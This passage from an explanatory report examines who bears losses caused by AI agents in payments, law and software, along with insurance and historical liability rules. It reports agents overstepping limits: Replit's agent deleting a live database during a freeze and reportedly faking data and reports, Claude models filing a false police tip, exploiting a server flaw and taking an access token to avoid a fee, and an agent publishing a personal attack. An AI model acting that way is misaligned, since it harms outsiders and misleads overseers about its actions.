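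The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. Firms must reimburse up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100. A victim who loses £10,000 can expect at least £9,900, and each firm pays £4,950. If the loss is £100,000, each firm pays £42,500 and the victim may have to bear the other £15,000.

Firms can refuse claims from people who took part in the fraud or were grossly careless, but they can't refuse vulnerable customers for carelessness. The rule also excludes payments abroad, most transfers between a person's own accounts, and ordinary disputes about goods. The coffee customer would get nothing because the merchant was genuine.

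A fraudster is to blame for these losses, so they aren't residual losses. But they resemble the one-lane street case in how they are split between the two firms, either of which might have stopped the payment even if neither was careless.

Over the first 18 months, firms reimbursed 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, or £316 million, and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The regulator found no sign that customers had become significantly less cautious.

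Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that monthly fraud losses in the first year of the rule were about 21% below their 2023 average. That is a fall of £73 million a year, compared with £44–56 million in extra annual costs for the firms. Losses fell most at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which suggests that the rule helped. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group, and victims of slow investment scams had often not yet reported them.

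The share of losses that firms reimburse still varies widely, from 21% to 94% when scams outside the rule are included, although some of that range reflects differences in record-keeping.

More recent industry data, reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), show that losses from this type of fraud rose 22% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The data include scams the rule doesn't cover and count cases when firms close them, so some of the increase may come from older frauds. The evaluation covers only the rule's first year, so it can't show whether the early improvement has lasted.

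The equal split gave receiving firms a new reason to look for criminals' accounts. But like the vehicle owners in Shavell's model, each firm bears only half the loss, so it has no financial reason to pay £60 for a check that would prevent £100 of fraud. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026 and announce its decision in May 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026).

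### Why negligence law often ignores lost money

A person who loses money through someone else's carelessness often can't recover it. Suppose a bank carelessly tests a trading agent, which floods the market with sell orders. Prices fall, and an investor with no connection to the bank sells and loses $5,000. In England and most American states, a negligence claim would probably fail even if the investor could prove what the bank did wrong.

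Courts call this *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. The cyclist's lost earnings don't count, because they result from an injury. In *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 profit it would have made on later batches if the power had stayed on.

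The rule exists mainly because there could be so many claimants. A car crash injures a few people, but a market disturbance can cost millions money. Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge, warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Economists add that much of the lost money goes to someone else. When the investor sells too cheaply, the buyer gains, so society loses much less than $5,000.

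The rule has exceptions, particularly for advisers and other professionals who take responsibility for a client's finances. People who deal with each other can also divide the risk by contract. Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contract to be the main basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. The coffee customer may therefore have a contract claim against the agent's provider, but the investor has no contract with the bank.

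### What British authorities said about responsibility in 2026

In *Growth and regulation*, published in July, the governor of the Bank of England, Bailey (2026), explained that someone who appoints a human agent is typically responsible for what the agent does within its instructions. If the agent goes beyond them, the agent becomes responsible instead. An AI agent can't take on that responsibility because it has no legal personality. Bailey asked whether the person who appointed it is therefore always responsible, and suggested that firms might then have to restrict their agents in ways that hold back innovation. He said this wasn't for the Bank to decide.

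*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a May 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, states that deployers keep legal responsibility for an agent's actions. That is clear enough for a bank running its own trading agent, but the deployer of a shopping agent could be either the company that offers it or the customer who uses it.

The government hasn't settled the matter either. In July, HM Treasury published *Modernising payment services regulation*, which asked whether the rules on consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November. Simmons & Simmons reports that a separate Treasury plan for AI in financial services calls for clear legal rules and dispute procedures for payments by agents.

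Even if the law made the provider answer for its agent's actions, the coffee customer would probably still have to rely on the contract, because the agent's mistake was reasonable.

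## Software: when an engineer and a coding agent together cause a loss

A *coding agent* is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands. A mistaken coffee order costs one customer $120, but the same kind of mistake by a coding agent in a company's live systems can interrupt many businesses that have never dealt with the agent's developer. Contracts determine who bears much of the resulting loss, and people without a contract usually bear their own losses.

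### The pilot accounts

A company runs an online booking service for hair salons. Before a new release, an engineer tells a coding agent to delete the test accounts. The company keeps 50 dummy accounts for automated testing, all with "test" in their labels. The accounts of 40 real salons that tried the new version early also have "test" in their labels, though everyone in the office calls these salons the pilot group.

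The agent asks for permission to delete 90 test accounts. That is about the number the engineer expected, so the engineer approves. The agent has also checked whether anybody is using the accounts, but the testing software makes bookings in the test accounts every day, so they look as busy as the real ones.

The company restores the data from a backup 24 hours later, at a cost of $20,000. Meanwhile, the 40 salons can't see their appointments or take new ones, and each loses $1,500 of business. Freelance stylists who rent chairs in those salons lose another $20,000 between them, which brings the total to $100,000.

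A new employee could easily have made the same mistake. A court might still blame the engineer for not opening the list, or the company for its confusing labels. But if the court accepts that the backup, the check and the approval were reasonable precautions, the loss comes from mismatched expectations, as on the one-lane street.

### The company's claim against the vendor

Vendors commonly supply software "as is" and make the customer responsible for checking its output and keeping backups. Their terms often limit total liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and lost data.

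If the booking company pays $1,000 a month for the agent, its claim can't exceed $12,000, even if the vendor was careless. The company might recover nothing if the exclusion for lost data covers the cost of restoring the data. With the pilot accounts, the company would have no claim for the cap to limit, because the vendor broke no promise.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce limits on liability. In England, limits in a business's standard terms generally have to be reasonable, and many American states won't let a cap protect a party from its own gross negligence. But striking out a cap doesn't give a customer a claim against a vendor that did nothing wrong.

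The contract may also contain an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's liability. Vendors often promise to cover copyright claims over the code their agents write, but that promise doesn't cover a deletion. Customers may promise to cover claims arising from their use of the agent. If a stylist sued the vendor, the vendor might send its legal bill to the booking company, even if the stylist's claim failed.

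### The salons and the stylists

The salons may have a better claim than anyone on the one-lane street, because a company can break a contract without being careless. If it promised that the service would be available 99.9% of the time, it allowed itself about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, and 24 hours is a breach however careful everyone was. What the salons recover depends on the wording:

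| The booking company's promise | What the 40 salons recover (of $60,000) |
|---|---|
| Reasonable skill and care | $0 |
| 99.9% availability, with a credit of a quarter of the monthly fee as the only remedy | $1,000, if each pays $100 a month |
| 99.9% availability, with no limit on damages | $60,000, if the lost business was foreseeable |

Small businesses usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms, which tend to resemble the first two rows. The third row's terms might not be expensive to offer. If one salon in 100 suffered a $1,500 loss like this each year, full compensation would cost $15 per salon a year, or $1.25 a month. But one large deletion could affect every salon at once, and the vendor's cap would prevent the booking company from passing on most of the cost.

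The stylists have no contract with the booking company or the vendor. Since their loss is purely financial, a negligence claim would probably fail even if somebody had been careless. The EU's new product rules wouldn't help them or the salons either, because those rules don't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day of the 12-day project, he found that the agent had deleted a live company database. Tom's Hardware reports that he asked the agent whether it had done this "without permission during a code and action freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. According to NDTV, he also accused it of hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports.

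The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version of the database, but he recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery system and worked on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything.

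Someone was probably at fault here. Deleting a database isn't a plausible way to observe a freeze, whereas the booking company's agent chose a plausible meaning for a vague instruction. Keeping development work away from live data is also an old precaution, and Replit started to introduce it over a single weekend, which suggests it could have done so earlier. Masad's post would help a claimant, although American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness.

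Lemkin might have had to bear part of any loss. He had complained of "rogue changes" and overwritten code before the ninth day, and a court could ask why the agent still had access to live data. He got the data back, so he lost mainly time.

### Amazon and "user error"

Amazon disputed whether the agent was to blame at all. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, two months earlier. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that there had been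 at least two such outages.

Amazon disagreed in an unusually direct public reply. GeekWire reports that the company acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region but blamed an employee's mistake in setting access controls. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes Amazon's summary, "user error, not AI error". Amazon also said that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false".

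The two accounts agree on more than the argument suggests. If somebody gave Kiro access it shouldn't have had, somebody at Amazon was arguably careless. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon has since required a second person's review for access to live systems, which seems a fairly easy precaution to take before letting any tool delete a customer-facing system.

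Amazon told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a coincidence, because the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error but didn't. The argument hardly matters to AWS customers, because Amazon built the agent, used it and ran the affected system. It would matter a great deal to an outside company that used Kiro on its own systems, which would bear the loss if the cause was "user error" but might have a claim against Amazon, subject to the contract, if the agent was at fault.

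### Anthropic's tests on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, includes cases involving outsiders with no contract. It describes how the company's Claude models exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid a limit in one of their tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

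In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it used the tip form to report seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

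The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police in early October, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. It also says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact", and it has turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

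This resembles the pilot accounts because the instruction was incomplete, but the result is harder to call reasonable. Many webpages contain forms, so anyone sending a model to random live pages could have expected it to find one. Anthropic could have banned submissions or used copies of the pages. And a careful person asked to try out a website wouldn't invent evidence about a murder. The best argument for Anthropic is that its list of prohibitions covered the more obvious dangers, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic took more than two months to notice.

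The other cases are less like innocent misunderstandings. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's website, so it found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the usual fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. An employee who did the same would probably be at fault. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

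These outsiders might recover little even if Anthropic was careless. The time police or university staff spent checking their systems is mostly a financial loss, and a bereaved family's distress at a false tip normally isn't enough for a negligence claim. The state agency may have the simplest case, because it could claim an unpaid fee based on the benefit Anthropic received, without having to prove carelessness.

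### Three kinds of interaction

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes basing liability on the instructions and logs, which matter in all these incidents. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action through plans that fit together. People stop supervising an AI system because it can appear to share their plans as a human partner does, although it doesn't. Yao wants courts to identify the point where the agent's actions departed from what the user had authorised.

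The rules depend on how the person and the system were working together:

- In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability applies.
- In *collaborative planning*, one side sets the direction and the other carries it out. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the method, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. If the person follows the AI's advice, the rules on professional carelessness and misleading advice apply.
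- In *autonomous drift*, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, for which the employer isn't liable. The developer is then strictly liable for a defective design.

A court would use the *interaction log*, a timestamped record of instructions, actions and approvals, to classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of steps led from that goal to the harm, and whether the agent had permission to take the harmful step. It would also ask whether the step was high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected other people, and whether the agent took it without confirmation.

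Yao's *Reasonable Agent* standard requires four safeguards. The developer must build the agent to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain it is and where its information comes from, and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer must also keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If logs are missing or incomplete, the court can draw an inference against the company that controlled them.

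### How Yao resolves four cases

In March 2026 the New York Times described a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as the agent's choice of method, so the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent had no spending limit and didn't ask first. The man would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts.

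The second case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If the interface presented the decisions as genuine, with no sources or warnings, Yao thinks the developer might be liable for misleading advice. If it told the lawyers to check and they didn't, the lawyers bear the main responsibility.

In the third example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, a companion chatbot gradually begins, without being asked, to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm. Yao calls this drift and would hold the developer strictly liable for failing to make the system check its direction.

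In the fourth case, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The agent's operator had let it fix bugs and write blog posts but hadn't reviewed the attack. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer may be mainly liable if the agent could publish such claims without any review.

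### The pilot accounts under Yao's framework

Yao's framework gives an answer in each of these cases partly because a safeguard was missing, such as a spending limit or a review. But the booking company's agent had the main safeguards. The engineer set a goal, the deletion followed from it, and the agent had permission and asked for confirmation. The log would therefore show that the agent chose a method to carry out an instruction and that the engineer approved it.

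The developer would argue that it had met the standard, and the company would argue that the engineer never knowingly approved deleting real accounts. If both are right, neither owes the salons anything in tort, even if jurors would rather blame the AI, as some mock jurors did in a similar story about deleted data.

The company's best argument is that the request should have warned that the agent was relying on labels alone. Such a warning would take almost no effort to add, and Yao's standard requires agents to show their uncertainty. But if every request carries a warning, engineers may stop reading them. Yao accepts that people may get used to confirmation requests and that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or users' behaviour.

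The comparison with contractors also has a weakness. A client usually escapes liability for a contractor's carelessness because the victim can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue the agent, so Yao needs a reason to make the developer pay, and the main one is that the developer failed to restrict the agent. Strict liability for drift also requires a defective design. A developer that had installed every sensible safeguard could therefore avoid liability on either ground.

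Drift might cause problems for users in California too, because arguing that the agent departed from its task on its own comes close to the autonomy defence that the state bars. A user there would probably have to argue instead that the harm was unforeseeable or that the developer deserved a larger share of the fault.

Yao's treatment of logs would be more useful to victims who can't prove fault. Without a log, the salons couldn't tell whether the agent had asked for approval, and the companies that know have a reason to keep quiet. Tracing a decision becomes harder when one agent creates others. Mukherjee and Chang imagine an agent that is asked for a market report and creates several other agents to copy protected material. The log would have to connect all of them to the original instruction.

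### What the booking company's insurance covers

A general liability policy wouldn't help the booking company even without an AI exclusion. The standard American form covers physical damage to tangible property, and under its definitions "electronic data is not tangible property". The new optional AI exclusions therefore change little for deleted data. They matter more for the coding agent's personal attack on the software maintainer, because general liability policies often cover defamation. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI, while a narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar claims.

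The company would claim first on its cyber policy. Some cyber policies cover only attacks, but others also cover accidental failures and pay to restore data. If the company's policy covered accidental failures and had a $10,000 deductible, the company would recover half of its $20,000 loss. The salons' lost business would fall under a separate policy, *technology errors and omissions* insurance, which pays what a technology company owes its customers for mistakes in its work. If the company owes the salons nothing, the insurer pays only for the company's legal defence. These policies commonly exclude refunds and service credits.

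An AI exclusion can remove even the cover for legal defense. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted one for professional liability policies that excludes claims arising from almost any use, development or deployment of AI. A company with that exclusion would have to pay its own lawyers if the salons sued over what the agent deleted.

Some insurers sell separate cover for AI. Since 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has offered a policy that can pay out when a system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Suppose an agent misunderstood one in 1,000 deletion requests during the assessment. The policy might pay if that rate later rose to five in 1,000. It probably wouldn't pay if the rate was unchanged and the request about the pilot accounts happened to be one the agent misunderstood.

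Yao also cites the AI liability insurance for small businesses that HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, announced in March 2026. Yao suggests insurers could charge less for agents that meet the Reasonable Agent standard and more for those that can drift without checks. This pricing would reward precautions, but it wouldn't help salons that are owed nothing.

The salons would do better with first-party cover for interruptions at their suppliers. These policies usually pay only for losses after a waiting period. If a salon's $1,500 loss were spread evenly over the 24 hours and its policy began to pay after 12, it would recover $750. A stylist could buy similar cover, but few people who rent a chair in a salon are likely to insure against a mistake in its booking software.

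## Which rules carry over from the road to medicine, finance and software

The patient with the missed tumour, the customer with the wrong coffee and the salons without bookings all suffered losses that were nobody's fault. In Germany, the keeper of a robotaxi that injures a pedestrian has to pay even if nobody was at fault. Legislators could write similar rules for hospitals, payment companies and software vendors, but the road rules rely on features of road accidents that harms in these fields often lack.

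### What the road rules depend on

Comparative fault needs records of what happened, because a jury can't divide fault between two parties without knowing what each did. After a crash there are usually skid marks, camera footage and traffic rules to compare the driving with. An AI agent's log can be more detailed than this evidence and still miss the cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that text on a web page can divert an agent from its task, and that the page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

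Germany's rule of dividing losses by operating risk works only when both sides pose comparable risks, as two cars do. A cyclist poses too little danger to weigh against a car's.

Keeper liability and no-fault schemes need a clear triggering event. Negligence law keeps most claims out by requiring proof of carelessness. If legislators remove that requirement, something else has to separate the losses that qualify from those that don't. A collision does this well because it happens at a known time and place, usually to someone who was unhurt just before.

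If a rule makes insurers pay first, it needs *compulsory insurance*, partly so that there is always an insurer to pay. Voluntary cover also tends to drive away the safest customers. Suppose half the companies expect $500 a year in claims, the other half expect $1,500, and insurers can't tell them apart. A premium of $1,000 would cover the average, but the safer companies would find it too expensive and leave, so insurers would have to charge the rest $1,500. Trout and colleagues consider the risk of this *adverse selection* high for AI agents, because companies know far more about their own safeguards than insurers do.

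Insurers also need *frequent and similar accidents* to set a price. A rough rule, such as an equal split, needs them too, because its mistakes cancel out only over many cases. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims involved a different product. They want insurers to rely more on tests of the current system. Tests should help with known kinds of failure, but they can't replace experience of unknown ones.

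Manufacturer residual liability must also meet the conditions Parisi sets for making any third party bear the loss. The third party must control the risk that remains when everyone else is careful, be able to find out whether they were careful, and have a way to charge the people whose activity creates the risk. In one of Parisi's examples, the operator of a swimming pool pays for accidents between careful swimmers, because the operator can supervise the pool better and recover the cost through the entrance fee. Parisi calls the rule a second-best solution because it assumes that the operator's spending on safety matters more than how much people swim.

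All these rules are easiest to justify for victims who had no chance to agree terms beforehand. The cyclist could hardly have negotiated with every robotaxi company in the city. A hospital and a software vendor can agree in advance who will bear a loss, and they probably know better than a legislator which of them can prevent it more cheaply.

### Ship collisions

Maritime law has tried several ways of dividing a loss between two parties that endanger each other. Under the Laws of Oléron, a code from about 1150, when a moving ship hit one at anchor, the two owners shared the damage equally if the moving ship's captain and crew swore that the collision was accidental. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975) quotes a treatise that explains such rules by the idea that a collision was "a common misfortune to be borne by all parties". A similar rule for cars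 would give the driver on the one-lane street half of the $60,000.

English judges reversed this in the nineteenth century. They divided the damage equally when both ships were at fault and left each owner to bear its own losses from accidents. American courts followed in 1855. Equal division meant judges didn't have to measure blame, but it could be very unfair. Suppose one ship is 10% at fault and suffers $10,000 of damage, while the other is 90% at fault and suffers $190,000. Under equal division, each owner bears $100,000, so the owner of the more careful ship pays the other $90,000. Dividing the loss by fault reduces that payment to $10,000.

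Countries also divided these losses differently, a problem that lawyers had discussed at international congresses since 1885, according to i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume II*. The 1910 Collision Convention divides losses by degree of fault, and splits them equally only if the faults are equal or nobody can establish their degrees (Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law*, 1910). If the collision was accidental or its cause is in doubt, each owner bears their own loss. A ship at fault owes only its own share of property damage, but an injured person can collect the whole award from any ship at fault.

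The United States kept equal division until *Reliable Transfer*. In December 1968 a tanker, the *Mary A. Whalen*, ran aground outside New York Harbor on a night when the Coast Guard's breakwater light wasn't working. The trial court put 25% of the fault on the Coast Guard and 75% on the ship, whose captain had guessed his position instead of using the radar. Under the old rule, the government had to pay half. The Supreme Court unanimously adopted division by fault and kept the equal split for cases where nobody can fairly measure the shares. It wasn't convinced that equal division encourages settlements, since two parties about equally to blame can agree on half each under either rule.

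The newer rule is fairer between careless shipowners, but someone has to investigate and weigh each side's conduct. It also gives nothing to an owner whose ship sinks in a pure accident. Shipowners can accept that because they normally insure their own vessels. Patients and hairdressers seldom have similar insurance, so this part of maritime law would leave them no better off than negligence does.

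### Workers' compensation

Injured factory workers in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States were in a worse position than the cyclist. They had to prove that their employer was careless, and even then they could lose if they had been careless themselves, if a fellow worker had caused the injury, or if they had knowingly accepted a dangerous job. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884. In 1897 Britain made employers in many dangerous trades pay for injuries without proof of fault, and most American states passed similar laws in the 1910s.

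Under American workers' compensation laws, injured workers receive medical care and part of their lost wages no matter who was at fault, but they generally can't sue their employer. Suppose an injury costs a worker $10,000 in medical bills and $18,000 in wages, and a court would add $30,000 for pain and suffering. A typical scheme pays the bills and two-thirds of the wages, or $22,000. A successful lawsuit would bring $58,000, or about $38,700 after the lawyer takes a third. On average, the worker does better under the scheme unless the chance of winning in court is above about 57%.

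American injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after this insurance had become compulsory. Trout and colleagues attribute the fall to better technology and safety practices, and say insurers' inspectors and engineers contributed. Much else changed in those decades, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the improvement came from the insurance.

Under workers' compensation schemes, workers and insurers still argued, but over whether the job had caused the injury rather than who was at fault. The cause is obvious when a hand is caught in a press, but not when a back gives out after years of lifting. Many early American laws didn't cover occupational diseases at all.

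Workers' compensation already covers some accidents involving AI. If a careful warehouse worker collides with a robot that is working properly, the employer's insurer pays. This works because the employment relationship determines who is covered and who pays the premiums. A patient has a comparable relationship with a hospital, but a stylist has none with the developer of a coding agent.

### Five rules in three fields

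The table applies the main road rules to losses that occur even though the people and the AI system all performed acceptably.

| Road rule | Medicine | Finance | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault | No help: courts already use it for careless treatment, but here there is no fault to divide | No help: there is no fault to divide, and negligence law seldom covers lost money anyway | No help: logs could support the percentages, but only if someone was careless |
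| Division by operating risk | No: the patient adds no danger to weigh against the tool's | Between firms only: two banks can share a loss, but a shopper poses no comparable risk | Between vendor and business customer only: outsiders add no risk, and nobody has an agreed way to measure the rest |
| Insurer pays first | Yes, with a new law: most doctors and hospitals have insurers, but the policies usually pay only for fault | Yes for payments: a bank or card company can refund the customer and recover the money later | Not yet: cover is voluntary, and insurers are adding AI exclusions |
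| Full no-fault scheme | Yes for listed treatment injuries; harder for missed diagnoses, because the patient was already ill | Yes for small payment errors; no for market losses, because one trader's loss is often another's gain | No for lost business: the chain of people affected has no obvious end |
| Manufacturer residual liability | Partly: the developer can improve the tool and charge per scan, but someone must separate the harm of delay from that of the disease | Partly: the provider can improve the agent and charge per purchase, but unlimited trading losses could ruin it | Only with a cap: the developer can reduce errors, but one bad update could harm thousands of customers |

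Payment errors resemble road accidents most closely. They are frequent and similar, the amount lost is known, and firms on both sides keep records. Suppose a shopping agent makes a million purchases a year and reasonably misunderstands one in 1,000, at an average cost of $120. Refunding every affected customer would cost the provider $120,000, or 12 cents per purchase. Some customers would call a change of mind a misunderstanding, so the provider might ask for the goods back or leave the first $20 of the loss to the customer. Payment firms in Britain split fraud losses equally, which suggests that they can operate a rule of this kind, although the victims there have usually lost much more than $120.

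In medicine, a law could require malpractice insurers to pay for certain injuries regardless of fault and let them recover the money from the developer if the tool was defective. Deciding which injuries to cover would be difficult. An AI system that miscalculates a radiation dose harms the patient at a known moment, so injuries from dosing errors would be fairly easy to include. Injuries from a missed tumour would be much harder to include, for the same reasons they are difficult to handle in the Nordic schemes.

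The pilot accounts satisfy only some of Parisi's conditions. The coding agent's developer has some control over how the agent interprets vague instructions, and the logs can show whether the engineer was careful. The developer can also charge the booking company for each task, but it can't charge the salons and stylists, whose losses depend on how heavily they rely on the booking service. Yao would normally assign fault from the logs, but accepts that compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund works better when the responsible party can't pay.

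### An event without clear limits

A collision is easy to recognise, but harm "involving AI" could soon include almost any office mistake. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background. A fund for AI accidents would have to decide which of these count, and lawyers might spend as long on that question as they now spend on fault.

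Insurers already have this trouble. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, including deepfake payment fraud and an outage at an important AI provider. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, notes that the two firms expected each kind to involve different policies but didn't say which ones. Excluding AI from a policy raises the same question in reverse, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if the exclusions are broad.

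Legislators could avoid much of the problem by defining the event without mentioning AI, as stock exchanges do when they cancel trades on price alone. Under a similar rule for booking software, each salon might receive $60 for every hour without service. The salons in the example would get $1,440 each for 24 hours, close to the $1,500 they lost. A salon that was closed that day would receive the same sum despite losing almost nothing, and a busy one that lost $4,000 would be $2,560 short. The method suits interruptions, which have a start and an end, but not missed tumours.

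### One model, many victims

Most car accidents are independent of each other, and insurers rely on that. Suppose 100,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000. An insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year, and if the losses are independent, the total will be between roughly $47 million and $53 million in 19 years out of 20. A premium of $500 per customer, plus a margin, is enough to cover the claims.

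Suppose the 1% is instead the chance of a faulty model update that harms every customer at once. The average cost is still $50 million a year, which matches the smallest of three scenarios in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026). But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in a bad year it owes $5 billion. Collecting that much from the $500 premiums would take a century.

Robotaxis share software too, so a bad update could affect a whole fleet. But their crashes would probably still happen one at a time, because each requires another road user to be in the wrong place, and the company could take the fleet off the road after the first few. A faulty coding agent could delete data at thousands of companies before anyone noticed. A mammography tool could cause harm more slowly, and the first symptoms might not appear for months. If an update raised its miss rate from 7% to 15%,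 it would miss another 480 cancers across a million screenings. If radiologists caught none of them, the patients would lose $144 million, at $300,000 each.

Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that develops standards for AI insurance. Insurers have responded by excluding large failures at these providers and limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no product that publicly offered to cover a provider failure that affects many policyholders. The danger may be smaller than the providers' market share suggests, because most application developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup, but a backup helps more with an outage than with a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers.

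The best available answer is to divide the loss into layers. America's Price-Anderson Act does this for nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with the rest. Under the same layers for AI, insurers would pay $500 million of the $5 billion loss and the industry would pay $4.5 billion. If the three main providers alone split the industry's share equally, each would owe $1.5 billion, even if it had done nothing wrong. That would give them a strong reason to check each other's safety, but perhaps also a reason to keep smaller rivals out.

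Such a scheme probably won't come soon. Leung and colleagues expect companies to start with backup models and narrow promises from providers, followed by member-owned insurance pools. They think a government guarantee would come last, because no AI failure has yet been large enough to force one. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, could also help, but the market has no agreed definition of an AI disaster. Until some larger layer of coverage exists, a no-fault rule for software would need a low cap on total payments. In a large failure, victims would each receive only a fraction of their loss.

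### Losses that contracts already divide

When companies can already share a risk by contract, a compulsory rule might force them to buy protection they don't want. In the booking example, full compensation might cost each salon $1.25 a month. A salon that keeps a paper diary as a backup could reasonably prefer a cheaper service without it.

If the law made the vendor pay for every mistake, the vendor would raise its price, and the customer might have preferred to buy its own insurance. This is a good argument against interfering between companies that can bargain, but it is weaker when one side writes the terms. Factory workers had contracts too, and legislators overrode them because workers had little power to negotiate about safety. AI providers also make only narrow promises to their customers now. Leung and colleagues explain that providers won't accept open-ended liability for everything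 their customers build.

A hospital's contract with its software vendor does not protect a patient who never saw it. Legislators could protect the patient by making the hospital's insurer pay first, while leaving the companies free to agree on whether the vendor must reimburse the insurer. The 1910 Convention set a precedent by giving injured people better protection than owners of damaged property.

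The stylists are harder to help, because it would be hard to write a law that compensated them but excluded the café next door that sold fewer lunches. The salons could promise their stylists a share of any compensation, but most suppliers' standard terms would leave very little to share.
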